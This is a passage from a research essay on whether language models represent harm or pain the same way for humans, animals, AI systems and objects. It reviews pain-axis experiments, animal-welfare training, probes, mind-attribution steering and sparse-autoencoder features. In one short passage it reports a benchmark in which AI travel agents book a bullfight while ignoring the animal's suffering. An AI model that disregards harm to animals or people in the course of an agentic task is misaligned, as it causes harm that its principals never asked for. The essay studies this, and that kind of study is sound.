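The labels depend heavily on the instructions given to the judge, and Tagliabue and colleagues draw no conclusion from the character tests about whether the axis follows the model, the Assistant or the assigned character. This caution is right, because results such as the masochist's are hard to interpret. He did not score lower, although someone who welcomes pain might be expected to. However, instruction-tuned models played him convincingly in only 22% of replies, and a masochist has no particular reason to enjoy having his work rejected.

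A further test used harms that make sense only for an AI, such as threats of shutdown. If the axis represented how bad an event is for a particular kind of being, these harms should score far lower when Speaker 2 is Maria, a nurse. Tagliabue and colleagues used the original conversations, which address the listener as an AI, and compared shutdown threats and jailbreak pressure with gaslighting, repeated rejection and insults. Under the six human, animal and object characters, scores for the AI-specific harms fell by about 0.09 relative to the others (95% interval 0.04 to 0.14), with a drop in 16 of the 25 models. The scores didn't fall under Claude and ARIA.

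The kind of being has some effect, but it is less than a tenth of the gap of about 1.0 between harm and the other speaker's suffering. The effect could be so small because the models played their characters poorly, so Tagliabue and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases in which at least 10 of the 20 replies were in character. The drop was still about 0.09, although only seven models qualified and the interval almost reached zero. The drop was also about the same in base models (0.093) as in instruction-tuned ones (0.084), so training a model to be an assistant probably doesn't explain why shutdown registers as slightly less painful for a nurse.

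### Swapping the speakers and putting them in a book

In the user-assistant swap described earlier, the assistant delivers the insults and the human is about to answer. The standardised scores hardly changed, but the gap on the pain axis before standardising shrank to a median of 0.77 of its original size, and it shrank in 17 of the 25 models. This is poor evidence that harm to the Assistant counts for more than harm to the user, because the gap shrank more on most other directions, falling to 0.64 on a random direction and 0.67 on fear. An assistant that abuses a user is unusual text, and unusual text may move activations less along any direction that separates the two sets.

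The fiction frame presents each conversation as dialogue between two characters in a book the user is writing. Nobody is mistreating the model, and it isn't asked to play a character. Harm still scored above the other speaker's suffering in all 25 models, but the median gap fell to 0.22.

The drop to 0.22 is large, but it is not specific to pain, so it can't show that the model treats the suffering of fictional beings as less real. The gap on the random direction fell even further, to 0.14, though that figure is unstable because this gap was less than half the size of S2's to begin with. Fear fell to 0.03 and sadness to 0.06. The frame also reduced the spread of all 420 scores to between 0.50 and 0.58 of its former size on every direction, including the random one, so about half of the loss would occur whatever was measured.

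The point where the activation is taken also matters. Here it is taken just before the model answers an author who wants help with a book, so the model's next words will probably be about the writing rather than the insulted character's reply. A fairer test of fictional patients would continue the story and take the activation just before that character speaks.

Harm to the character in the book still scores 0.48 above the neutral conversations in standardised units, compared with 0.81 without the frame. After allowing for the smaller spread of scores with the frame, roughly a third of the original rise remains. If the direction responded only to real harm to the model, its score shouldn't rise here at all.

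### Five answers to the question of whose state it is

Tagliabue and colleagues leave open five interpretations of the pain axis. Each has some support, and most are affected by a debate about the nature of the Assistant that grew quickly during 2026.

The axis may represent the state of whoever has the next turn in the chat format. The swap supports this, as does Shiller's (2026) observation in *Privilege, Dominance, and Personas*, a post for the AI welfare organization Eleos AI, that a model runs the same process over every token of a conversation and can predict both the user's lines and the assistant's. The user it predicts is therefore just as much a persona as the assistant. Marks and colleagues add that models use the same internal representations for the Assistant as for other characters. If that is right, there is no reason for the Assistant to have its own pain direction.

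A close alternative is that the axis follows the person addressed, who is identified by the conversation's content rather than its format. The character tests favour this version, since the standardised gap was 1.07 both with the chat template and with plain speaker labels. The fiction frame also fits, because there the user is addressing the model but the insults are aimed at someone else. In all the two-party conversations, though, the person addressed is also the next to speak, so a test would need three speakers to separate the two. If Ann insults Ben and Carla is about to reply, a high score would suggest that the axis follows the next speaker, while a low score would favour the person addressed.

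The axis might also represent a kind of pain that only AI systems have. The best evidence for this is the drop in AI-specific harms, which appeared when the assigned character was a nurse or a teapot but not when it was Claude or ARIA. Models also have features that could form such a representation. Marks and colleagues report that features for chatbots such as Alexa, and for computer-controlled characters in video games, are often active when a user talks to an assistant. But the axis comes from sentences about people, it responds to insults aimed at a human in the swap, and the drop in AI-specific harms is tiny.

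The model's representation of itself is a stronger candidate explanation. On this view, Rex and the teapot score alike because the model keeps representing the Assistant while playing them. Results from Danilov and colleagues give this some support. Features that induce the Assistant's habits, such as offering help, were active on average in 82% of Assistant conversations and in 57% when the model played a character. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for all four characters. An early feature for being an artificial system was active in 47% to 99% of samples, depending on the character. For characters in stories the model wrote, the Assistant's features were almost entirely absent, apart from that early one. This explanation would predict both that assigned identities change nothing and that a fictional frame shrinks the gap.

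The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the random direction shrank in the fiction frame too, and it presumably represents nobody. The setups also differed, since Danilov and colleagues assigned their characters in a chat model's system prompt and the pain axis tests used no chat template. Marks and colleagues show that a chat model can behave much like a base model without a template. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given only a request for a poem about cats, with no chat formatting, it continued the request as a fragment of a computer file. The models in the pain axis character tests may likewise have been continuing a transcript between two strangers rather than playing an assistant who plays a dog.

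The swap is the main obstacle to the self-representation reading, because there the human is about to speak. A defender could answer that the Assistant persona also influences the user's turns. Shiller calls this dominance, meaning that a model's habits for one persona take over its handling of the others. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss decides between a pleasant task (a probability puzzle) and a repugnant one (planning to poison a city's water). When heads meant the puzzle, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 variants it kept favouring the task it prefers as the Assistant, while its base model gave the two outcomes roughly equal probability. In Shiller's own trials with open models, Qwen 3 32B could continue a user's message in something like the user's voice, but Gemma 4 31B either repeated one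 word endlessly or switched to answering as the assistant.

Dominance might explain the swap in heavily trained chat models, but it can't explain why the 11 base models, which have had no such training, show the same order of scores. The self-representation reading would require a base model to have something like a self to represent, which is unlikely in a program that continues any document in any voice.

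The last interpretation is that the axis corresponds to a pain-like state of the model, one that does some of what pain does for an animal. Tagliabue and colleagues cite the axis's weaker response to other people's pain as evidence for this. But that evidence is also consistent with the model tracking how the next speaker has just been treated so that it can write a suitable reply, as a novelist does for a character. The results for the teapot and the human user make this more mundane explanation more likely.

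On all five readings, the state belongs to somebody, but Shiller, in a different context, raises a doubt about this. A model may process a conversation as one scene, in which the user's aggression and the assistant's defensiveness aren't fully distinct. The axis could then track hostility between the speakers, which would be enough to explain why switching between Rex, Maria and the teapot makes no difference. Users who insult themselves only partly fit this idea, because their scores are still above neutral.

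Of the five readings, the two that refer to a position in the conversation need the fewest extra assumptions, but the character tests can't rule out the others. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a model into a new identity, because a model can easily ignore a one-line introduction. The choice between the five readings matters less than it seems for the question of patient categories, because under every reading except the AI-specific one, the test has mostly compared roles rather than kinds of beings that suffer.

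### Varying the human-like wording on purpose

Experimenters can't remove human-like description from every text, but they can make it a factor in the design by describing the same injury in three ways: what the patient does, what happens in its body, and what it feels. The following sentences are new and untested. In each, a heavy door has just closed on a hand, a trotter, a mechanical gripper or a spout.

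| | Behavioural | Physiological | Emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | She holds the pen in her other hand all day. | Her fingers swell, and her pulse goes from 70 to 110. | She is miserable and dreads the door. |
| Pig | It stands on three legs all day. | Its trotter swells, and its pulse goes from 80 to 120. | It is miserable and dreads the door. |
| Robot | It lifts with its other gripper all day. | Its motor heats up, and its current goes from 2 to 5 amps. | It is miserable and dreads the door. |
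| Teapot | It drips on the table all day. | A crack runs from its spout to its base. | It is miserable and dreads the door. |

Each description of harm needs a matching version in the same style in which the patient is unharmed. In the pig's three unharmed versions, the door misses it, and the pig either stands on four legs, has a pulse that stays at 80, or is cheerful and ignores the door. A chatbot needs a social version of the harm, in which a user mocks every answer and the chatbot's replies get shorter. The physiological version is the hardest to write for a chatbot, since the nearest equivalent is a log of the system's internal measurements.

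A small calculation shows how much the emotional column could mislead on its own. Suppose a model represents harm to nurses and harm to pigs by unrelated vectors of length 1, and the word "miserable" adds the same vector of length 2 to both, at right angles to the rest. Then

emotional texts: cos = 4 / (1 + 4) = 0.8

behavioural texts: cos = 0 / 1 = 0

A study that used only emotional descriptions would report a strong common direction where the model has none for harm itself.

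If a direction is patient-general, a probe trained on nurses in one style should detect the hurt pig in all three styles. If the direction responds to human-like description, the probe should detect the miserable pig, miss the three-legged one, and score the miserable teapot as high as the miserable pig. The teapot is the most useful row because nobody thinks a cracked teapot suffers, so its score with emotional wording estimates what that wording contributes by itself. A model might also represent a teapot in a story as a being that suffers because the text describes it that way. Comparing the teapot in a fairy tale with the teapot in an insurance claim would help distinguish this from an effect of the wording alone.

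Severity is harder to control. "Miserable" states that the pig suffers, while a pig on three legs may be in slight pain or in agony. The emotional texts could therefore score higher only because they describe worse suffering. Human raters should judge how badly off each patient is, so that the experimenter can compare only texts with similar ratings. Varying the smaller signals of personhood separately would also help. For example, "The sow, which lost the use of a leg" and "Rosie, who lost the use of a leg" describe the same injury but differ in a name and a pronoun.

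The texts should keep the patient in the third person throughout, since the character tests show that the reply position easily hides everything else. Danilov and colleagues found a feature in Gemma that is active when the model speaks as a character or writes a story. It was active in only 4% of ordinary Assistant conversations, but in 23% when the user expressed stress, and the replies then sometimes became theatrical, with stage directions. Distressing text can thus push a model towards playing a part, so a harm direction built from chats may partly reflect that shift. Measuring the feature on both the harmed and the unharmed texts would show how much.

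## Evidence on animals from training, probes and attributed minds

A literature search found no published study that trains a harm probe on texts about humans and tests it on texts about animals. Tagliabue and colleagues included a talking dog in their pain axis study, but they subjected him to the same gaslighting and insults as the human characters, so the study doesn't provide this test. The evidence on animals is less direct and comes from a model trained to care about animal welfare, a probe for how a text discusses animals, questions about which beings have minds, and tests of moral judgment.

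The data for a rough version of the missing test already exist. *BeaverTails* (2023) is a public dataset of questions and answers labeled for 14 kinds of harm, including animal abuse. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) counts 3,480 training examples of animal abuse in the dataset's larger release, about twice as many as for child abuse. An experimenter could train a probe on question-answer pairs about hurting people and test it on pairs about hurting animals, after dropping pairs with both labels. But the probe would detect dangerous questions and answers rather than suffering.

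Most of the other evidence concerns what models write, and the same behaviour can have different internal causes. Suppose a model's concern for a patient is s × w, where s is how bad it represents the patient's state to be and w is the weight it gives that patient. For a farmed pig, the concern is 0.18 if s = 0.9 and w = 0.2, or if s = 0.2 and w = 0.9. In the first case the model represents the pig's pain almost fully but discounts it, and in the second it barely represents the pain. Real models may not multiply two numbers, but either cause could still produce the same benchmark score.

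### Kindness to humans after training on animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on a few thousand synthetic documents about animal welfare. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the documents in formats such as policy memos, research abstracts and news articles. One is a grant proposal to study whether pheromone diffusers calm cats in animal hospitals. The documents present attention to welfare as something that competent institutions practise and get better results from, but they never tell the reader to care about animals.

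The main test was ANIMA, a benchmark of 26 questions. A language model judges each answer on up to 13 criteria, such as whether it offers a less harmful alternative. Several questions don't mention welfare. In one, a farmer needs to spray 1,200 acres of corn against aphids, and in another a city wants to move a colony of foxes out of a park.

The model trained on documents scored 76.8%, compared with 40.4% for a model trained on questions and answers about animals. The documents had an advantage because they contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the questions and answers. The lead shrank to 6.2 percentage points after 2,500 samples of ordinary instruction tuning, and to 0.5 after 5,000.

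Over those 5,000 samples, which had nothing to do with animals, the question-and-answer model's score rose from 40.4% to 51.7%. Similar tuning had raised an untrained Llama from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%. Part of an ANIMA score therefore measures how well a model answers questions of any kind.

For the test on humans, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a control model in the same way on documents about urban density, which they chose as a politically similar topic. The animal documents dealt only with animals. Even so, the model trained on them scored higher than the control on a set of questions about compassion towards humans (p = 0.007), and it still did after instruction tuning (p = 0.009). On ANIMA it scored 55.7% and the control 44.8%. (In their summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Brazilek and Tidmarsh attach this gap of 11 points to the human questions, but in the paper it belongs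 to the animal benchmark.)

Brazilek and Tidmarsh take the result as evidence that the training strengthened "general compassion representations rather than entity-specific associations". This is close to claiming a patient-general representation. The behaviour generalised from animals to humans, but they measured no activations, so nobody knows whether the model's internal representations of harm to a pig and harm to a nurse became more similar.

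A change of character would explain the result equally well. According to the default template for the documents, empathy for other species comes naturally to an AI system once its developers have trained it to be helpful, harmless and honest. A model could learn from this that AI assistants are caring, and a caring assistant would be kind to humans too. In a separate experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that documents with the link to AI produced a higher ANIMA score than documents without it. The model trained on animals also deferred less to users. It became more reluctant to give up compassion to gain capability, as one would expect, but also more reluctant to give up capability to gain compassion. A model that had simply come to value compassion should have become more willing to make the second trade.

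The training may also have raised w for every patient and left s unchanged. The documents repeatedly use phrases such as "sentient beings" and "welfare considerations", which apply equally to humans.

It is also unclear how much the human questions have to do with suffering. Only five are about compassion. In one, a user is tired of a homeless person who asks for money outside the office every morning. In another, a parent thinks that a daughter's coming out as transgender is a phase. A good answer requires tact and tolerance at least as much as a response to pain. Before instruction tuning, both models often drifted into gibberish or other languages. They did so about equally often, so this probably doesn't explain the gap, but it makes the scores noisier. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also ran many comparisons without correcting for multiple testing. They suggest training a further control on documents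 about human welfare to show whether animals have any special role in the effect.

The model checkpoints and training data are public, so the internal comparison is feasible. One would compute d(nurse) and d(pig) from narrated passages in both the animal-trained model and the control. If the training strengthened a shared representation, the two directions should have a larger common part in the animal-trained model. If the training instead changed the Assistant's character, the directions should be about the same in both models, and differences should appear mainly where the model answers as the Assistant.

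### A probe for how a text discusses animals

CaML, the research group behind the training study, has also released a linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B. It is described in a model card, *Compassion Probe V7 (Style-Controlled)* (CaML Research, 2026), not in a paper. The training set has 106 pairs of short answers to questions about animals. In each pair, one answer emphasizes the animals' welfare and the other their usefulness, and both have the same length and neutral academic tone. The AUC is 0.991 at layer 8, 0.998 at layer 12, 0.985 at layer 16 and 0.976 at layer 20. Cross-validated accuracy is at least 97% at all four layers.

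In the card's fish example, the welfare answer points out that fish show fewer signs of stress after a painkiller, which suggests that they feel pain. The other answer points out that fish under less physical stress have better flesh and less tissue damage, which is profitable. Because both answers describe stressed fish, a direction built from the difference between them will lose much of the information about stress, along with much of what else they share. It will keep whether the writer treats the stress as a problem for the fish or for the business.

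The probe therefore detects a way of discussing animals rather than their suffering. It might well give a high score to a philosopher's account of a contented hen and a low one to a fish farm's record of burned gills, whereas a harm direction should do the reverse. An experimenter could tell the two apart by varying the fish's condition and the framing independently, so that injured and healthy fish each appear in a welfare text and in a business text. The same four texts are easy to write for a nurse with a scalded arm, since a text can focus on her pain or on what her sick leave costs the hospital.

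CaML validated the probe on Llama's ordinary answers to the Animal Harm Benchmark, later renamed ANIMA. The probe's scores correlated with the benchmark's at 0.428, accounting for only about 18% of the variance. Shared wording may explain part of this correlation, because the training pairs come from the benchmark's own scenarios and the benchmark's judge relies partly on lists of phrases. For epistemic humility, the judge checks for expressions like "based on current evidence", so an answer full of such phrases could score well with both the probe and the judge.

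According to the card, the probe is weak at distinguishing harm to one animal from harm to a thousand and at detecting whether a text treats species equally. CaML warns that the probe may not work on other subjects, such as human medical ethics, and reports no test on human cases.

Such a test could use the work of Cadile (2025), who looked for a direction for willingness to sacrifice task efficiency to meet a human need in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*. The best layers reached AUCs of 0.996 to 1.00 in three models, one of them an uncensored variant of Llama 3.1 8B. A researcher could extract this direction and CaML's from the same model and compute their cosine. But Cadile contrasts human needs with efficiency, and CaML contrasts animal welfare with productivity. The two directions might agree merely because both point away from efficiency, just as directions for unrelated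 harms agree when both are contrasted with sentences about trains. A fair comparison would contrast animal welfare with something else, such as tradition or taste.

### Which beings a model credits with minds

A model might represent little of a fish's suffering because it doesn't represent the fish as having much of a mind. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*. They had Llama 3 8B and two Gemma 2 models answer 21 questions on a scale from 0 to 10, including whether the average fish has free will, whether a cheetah experiences emotions, and whether a car has free will.

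Kim and colleagues then built a consciousness vector, the difference in mean activation between texts in which a model claims to be conscious and texts in which it denies it. Adding this vector to the activations raised the models' rating of their own minds from 2.17 to 7.04. Separately, disabling much of the models' safety training had a similar but smaller effect. The table gives the models' ratings for everything else, alongside answers from 500 people in the US. The rises are differences between the means that Kim and colleagues report.

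| Rated being or thing | Unmodified models | Safety training disabled | Consciousness steering | Rise under steering | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology (cars, robots, televisions) | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | +4.94 | 1.86 |
| Nature (mountains, wind, trees) | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | +4.73 | 2.36 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | +4.54 | 2.57 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | +3.50 | 6.25 |
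| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | +0.11 | not asked |

Among the non-human categories, attributed mind rose most for technology and least for animals. The figures give little support to Kim and colleagues' suggestion that the models may have an AI-centric bias, in which they attribute minds first to the things most like themselves. Ratings for mountains and wind rose more than those for chatbots and ended further above the human ratings. The pattern also varied by model, with technology rising most in Llama, nature in the smaller Gemma and chatbots in the larger one.

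Steering may instead have pushed every answer towards about 7. The lower a category started, the more it rose, and the five categories, which had been up to 5.12 points apart, ended within 0.72 of one another. This would explain why animals rose least of the non-human categories, since they started closest to 7. General reasoning and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think) stayed intact under steering, so the models hadn't broken down, but they may have become more inclined to agree. Asking the steered models to what extent a car has lungs would help show how much of the rise comes from a general tendency to agree.

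On average, the unmodified models rated animals' minds 2.2 points lower than people did, but their ratings of technology, nature and chatbots were within 0.2 points of people's. Kim and colleagues attribute this to safety training that discourages models from claiming minds of their own and also leads them to attribute less mind to animals. The models differed widely, with Llama rating animals at 6.23, almost the same as people, and the two Gemma models rating them at about 3. If attributing less mind to a patient weakens a model's representation of harm to it, d(fish) should be shorter relative to d(nurse) in Gemma than in Llama, but nobody has checked this.

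The questions about animals don't settle this, because none of them mentions pain or injury. A model can output that a fish has no free will and still represent a hook through the fish's lip as painful.

Kim and colleagues also compared internal directions in the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B. For each version, they computed a single mind-attribution direction from statements that affirm or deny minds in animals, nature, technology and chatbots, then measured its angle to a direction for refusing dangerous requests. The angle was 100° in the base version and 110° in the chat version, so the mind-attribution direction pointed slightly further away from refusal and towards compliance in the chat version. Statements about the physical properties of the same subjects, such as a robot's durability, showed no significant change. Because the mind-attribution direction pools all four categories,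 it can't show whether a model represents the mind of a cow and the mind of a chatbot in the same way. Computing a separate direction for each category from their existing statements would give a transfer matrix for attributed minds.

### Why models show little concern for farmed animals

The most detailed behavioural results on animals are from 2025 and cover models that newer ones have since replaced. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4, on 1,003 statements that express speciesism (discrimination based on species). In a typical statement, someone is delighted with a soft new jacket made of genuine pigskin. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but judged only 34% morally wrong.

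The 86% is weak evidence that the models represented the harm and treated it as acceptable. All the statements are speciesist, so a model that labelled every statement speciesist would score 100%. Recognising an attitude as speciesist is also different from representing what happens to the pig, which the sentence about the jacket doesn't mention.

The variation between statements is more informative. Models condemned the use of animals for meat in 28% of cases, for leather in 30%, for hunting in 38% and for fur in 49%. Animals die for both leather and fur, so a failure to represent their deaths would not explain why models object more often to fur. Jotautaitė and colleagues point out that the order roughly follows Western norms. In another test, models often wrote justifications for harming farmed animals but refused to write them for other animals. Pigs and dogs have similar capacities for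 pain, and training data includes plenty of text about both, so this looks more like a difference in w than in s. It isn't proof, because texts about pigs are more often about pork, and the pig's pain may be less prominent in what a model learns.

When Jotautaitė and colleagues made models choose whom to save, the models preferred one human to several animals more often than people do. But the models showed no preference between species when the human and the animal had equal cognitive capacities, and they tended to save the animal when it was more capable. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models may give weight to capacity rather than to species as such, which would be an effect on w. However, a description of an animal's abilities also gives the model information about what the animal stands to lose, so it could equally raise s.

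The fine-tuning study of animal-welfare writing also supports the weighting explanation. On the test that avoids the vocabulary artefact described earlier, Brazilek and Dunn found that passages with concrete sensory description reduced Llama 3.2 1B's preference for the answer that favours the animals. They advise writers to assert a position instead of describing a scene neutrally. If the model barely represented what animals go through, we would expect vivid description to help.

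Newer benchmarks are consistent with this but don't settle the question. *CompassionBench*, an article on the non-profit Faunalytics' website about the benchmark of that name, reports that almost all models did worse when animal welfare conflicted with cultural or religious practices. The practice doesn't change how much the animal suffers, so this again suggests that the models weigh its suffering against something else. Scores also fell on non-English questions, but a weaker representation is a more natural explanation for that drop.

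Other tests look at what models do when they act as agents. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a model books travel activities from requests that mention neither animals nor their welfare. A companion article, *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?*, points out that a model may condemn cruelty in conversation and ignore it while doing another job. When a model books the bullfight, the internal cause is particularly unclear. The model may give the bull's pain no weight, or its activations may never have represented the pain while it was comparing prices and dates. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether agents will pay to avoid killing animals. A price is a convenient measure of concern, but it still combines s and w.

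An internal comparison could separate them by keeping the species and the injury fixed and changing only whether the pig is raised for meat or kept as a pet. In each passage, a gate swings shut on a pig's foot. Half the passages describe a pig that a farm is fattening for bacon, and the other half describe a family's pet. Each passage also has a version in which the gate misses. The injuries range from a bruise to a shattered bone, which gives the harm score a scale. The owner then asks whether a vet's visit is worth the money. An experimenter would measure the difference in harm score between the hit and the miss at the end of the passage, before the question, and again at the reply position.

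If the model under-represents harm to farmed animals, the difference will already be smaller for the bacon pig at the end of the passage, where its shattered bone might score no higher than the pet's bruise. If the model represents both injuries equally but gives one less weight, the differences will match there, and only the advice about the vet will differ. The scores might also match at the end of the passage but diverge at the reply position, which would mean the model discounts the farmed pig's pain after representing it.

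## What sparse autoencoder features show

In most of the tests so far, an experimenter chooses a distinction and writes texts that differ in it. A sparse autoencoder learns its directions without labelled texts, so it might reveal whether a model represents harm differently for different patients, without an experimenter choosing that distinction. Ideally, one would look up the feature for pain and check whether it is active on the text about the pig.

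### How features get trained and labelled

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature activations, most of them zero, and the decoder adds up the matching directions to rebuild h:

f_i = max(0, e_i·h + b_i)

ĥ = c + Σ f_i w_i

Here w_i is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, e_i is the vector with which the encoder detects it, and b_i and c are constants. Training adjusts all of these on activations from a large body of text to make the following sum as small as possible:

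|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the error in the reconstructed activation. The second penalizes active features, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active at each token and makes the reconstruction worse.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance. The unexplained variance, up to 35%, could contain some information about harm. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so even an SAE with millions of features may have none for a rare patient such as an injured octopus.

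Training doesn't name the features, so their labels are guesses about what they respond to, based on the texts that activate them most. Suppose the top 20 texts for a feature all come from hospital memoirs. The label "pain and suffering" fits them, but so do "illness" and "first-person distress", and nothing in the texts favours one over another. The top texts will also rarely mention animals such as pigs, because people write mostly about people.

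A feature labeled "pain" may be active on texts without pain, or inactive on texts with it. Templeton and colleagues tested for the first error by having Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activations of each of four features matched the feature's label. Strong activations nearly always matched, but weaker ones matched less well. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for instance, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. They found it harder to measure how reliably a feature is active on texts that fit its label. This reliability matters more for comparing patient categories, because a "pain" feature that is active only on human pain would still get a perfect score on the first test.

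Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, provide a template for testing feature labels. They took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text and inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into the ordinary text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this alone activated 45% to 90% of the features. A language model then wrote counterexamples for 248 of the remaining features. These were either texts without reasoning that activated the feature to more than half its original maximum, or paraphrases of reasoning that left it below 5%. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

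This is a strict standard, and a feature that fails it may still respond partly to reasoning, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. The following example illustrates their reason for expecting such failures. Suppose the word "pain" adds 1 to an activation along one direction, while the meaning of a particular injury adds 0.2 along each of 100 others. The meaning's total length is 2, twice that of the word. If the features lie along these directions, a sparsity penalty with λ = 0.5 lowers every feature activation by λ/2, or 0.25, and sets those below 0.25 to zero. The word keeps an activation of 0.75, while all 100 activations for the meaning become zero. The example assumes that injuries vary too much for a single feature to cover them.

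### Comparing features across patients

The comparison would start with the 50 features whose activation rises most from texts about unhurt nurses to texts about hurt nurses, and the equivalent 50 for pigs. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, two random sets of 50 would share 0.15 features on average, so almost any overlap exceeds chance. Overlaps between other sets of texts are more useful baselines. If two halves of the nurse texts share 30 of their top 50 features, then 24 shared between nurses and pigs is close to the most one could expect. But if nurses and dented cars share 22, the overlap between nurses and pigs mainly reflects damage in general.

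A cut-off at 50 also makes the result depend on small differences in rank. A better test takes every feature selected on nurses and measures its AUC on hurt and unhurt pigs, whether or not it is on the pig list.

Each shared feature then needs to be tested on texts that could show its label is wrong. For a feature labelled "pain and suffering", these would include a French bakery's sign for "pain de campagne" and a sentence about a baker who takes great pains over the crust, neither of which involves suffering. They would also include a description of a pig that won't put weight on its leg, written without any word for pain. A feature labelled "animal suffering" also needs texts about a hurt nurse and a healthy pig, since it may respond to injuries in general or to any mention of livestock.

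### The search for a pain feature

Before building their pain axis, Tagliabue and colleagues looked for pain among existing labelled features in three models: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 2B. They used the 200 core sentences in both versions (S1 and S2) and in the first and third person, and read the features both at the last token and averaged over all tokens, for a total of 1,600 runs per model. For each condition they computed 15 contrasts, such as all pain against all controls, or physical pain against harmless bodily sensations. They ranked the features in each contrast by difference in activation and kept those that appeared in the top 50 of at least three contrasts.

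None of the 110 retained features reliably tracked pain. Most captured the expression of emotion, general negative valence, or situations of escape, injury and recovery. One, labelled "the user is expressing a subjective emotional experience", appeared in 12 of the 15 contrasts. Of the seven features labelled "pain" or "pain and discomfort", only one activated, in one or two contrasts. None activated when the researchers put "I am a human in pain" before the painful sentences. Yet the models completed all 20 sentences about physical pain with "Pain", so the information was available to them.

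The result for the seven labelled features is surprising because the added sentence contains the word in their labels. They may respond only at that word, in which case a reading at the last token would miss the response. The result for the other 110 is harder to judge. If labels are misleading, as Tagliabue and colleagues conclude, one of these features could be tracking pain under the wrong label. The feature that appeared in 12 contrasts is an obvious candidate, and comparing its activation on first-person joy and first-person pain would test this. The three-contrast rule may also have excluded features that respond to only one kind of pain.

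All the sentences are about people, so the search could not have shown whether a feature also activates for other patients. It does show that one can't simply pick a feature labelled "pain" and test it on pigs.

### Twelve emotions in a small model

A small 2026 experiment seems to have found much cleaner features. An independent researcher had Gemma 3 1B write two stories for each of 12 emotions without naming the emotion, then trained an SAE with 2,304 features on the resulting 14,252 tokens. Among features exclusive to one emotion, the cosine between any two emotions was exactly 0. The researcher took this as evidence that emotions decompose into separate features.

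Features exclusive to one emotion can't overlap with those exclusive to another, whatever the model represents, so selecting such features guarantees perfect separation. Before that selection, the cosine similarities between the emotions' feature activations ranged from 0.95 to 0.99. A study that kept only the features exclusive to hurt nurses and those exclusive to hurt pigs would also find perfect separation, even if the model had a single harm direction.

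The dataset is also very small, with about six tokens per feature. With two stories per emotion, a feature that appears only in the sad stories may represent the plot of one of them. A principal component analysis of the 12 average activations is more informative because it doesn't depend on exclusive features. The first component (36% of the variance) separated happy from sad, and the second (19%) separated excited from calm. This agrees with the work on valence described earlier, but 12 points are few, and the stories were not sorted by who has the emotion.

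### Three explanations for the missing pain feature

Tagliabue and colleagues consider three explanations for their null result. Pain may be spread over many features with other labels, the SAE may not decompose the pain direction cleanly, or the models may have no distinct representation of pain and use a mix of other representations when they write about it.

A strong signal can be hard to find when it is split across many features. Suppose a model represents pain with 25 features at right angles to one another, each contributing equally. If the total gap between painful and painless texts is 3, as in the earlier examples, a probe along the combined direction has an AUC of 0.98. Each feature alone has a gap of 3/√25 = 0.6 and an AUC of only 0.66, so a search that ranks features one by one could easily miss all 25.

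One could tell the first explanation from the second by training one pain probe on the reconstructed activation ĥ and another on the error h − ĥ. If the probe on ĥ works, the features together contain the information. If only the probe on the error works, the SAE has lost it.

The linear pain direction counts against the third explanation. Tagliabue and colleagues found it in the same three models and 22 others, and it separated pain from the controls in all 25. With pooled controls throughout, S2 was far more similar to S1 than to fear or negative emotion. If pain were only a mix of fear and general unpleasantness, subtracting the controls for both should have left little, and what remained should have differed between datasets.

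Any two sets of texts with different means have a direction between them, so finding one would not be enough. This evidence also does not exclude a mix of narrower states, such as shame, grief and rejection, with no common core. Building the direction from four kinds of pain and testing it on the fifth would address that possibility.

Tagliabue and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two results. A hot stove and a scolding teacher both hurt, but one brings to mind kitchens and the other schools. A model could represent "this hurts" along one direction, while its SAE features capture the source and context of each pain. If the patient is part of that context, the features might differ between a nurse and a pig even though both share the direction.

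### When too few features are active

Features can also be wrong because of how the trainer sets L0, the average number of features active per token. Most work has treated L0 as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested this on artificial data with five known features, each present 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. One feature tended to occur with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five exactly, but one with an L0 of 1.8 mixed a piece of that feature into each of the others. When that feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, the SAE with the lower L0 mixed in a negative piece.

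Reconstruction error, the usual measure of an SAE's quality, doesn't reveal whether its features are mixed. On a larger artificial dataset with a true L0 of 11, two SAEs were limited to 5 active features. The one with mixed features had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the one with the correct features.

Ordinary text probably mentions pain with people far more often than with software. An SAE with too low an L0 could therefore learn a pain feature that mixes in some of the "person" direction and a negative amount of the "software" direction. That feature would be more active for the nurse than for the chatbot, even if the model represented their harm identically.

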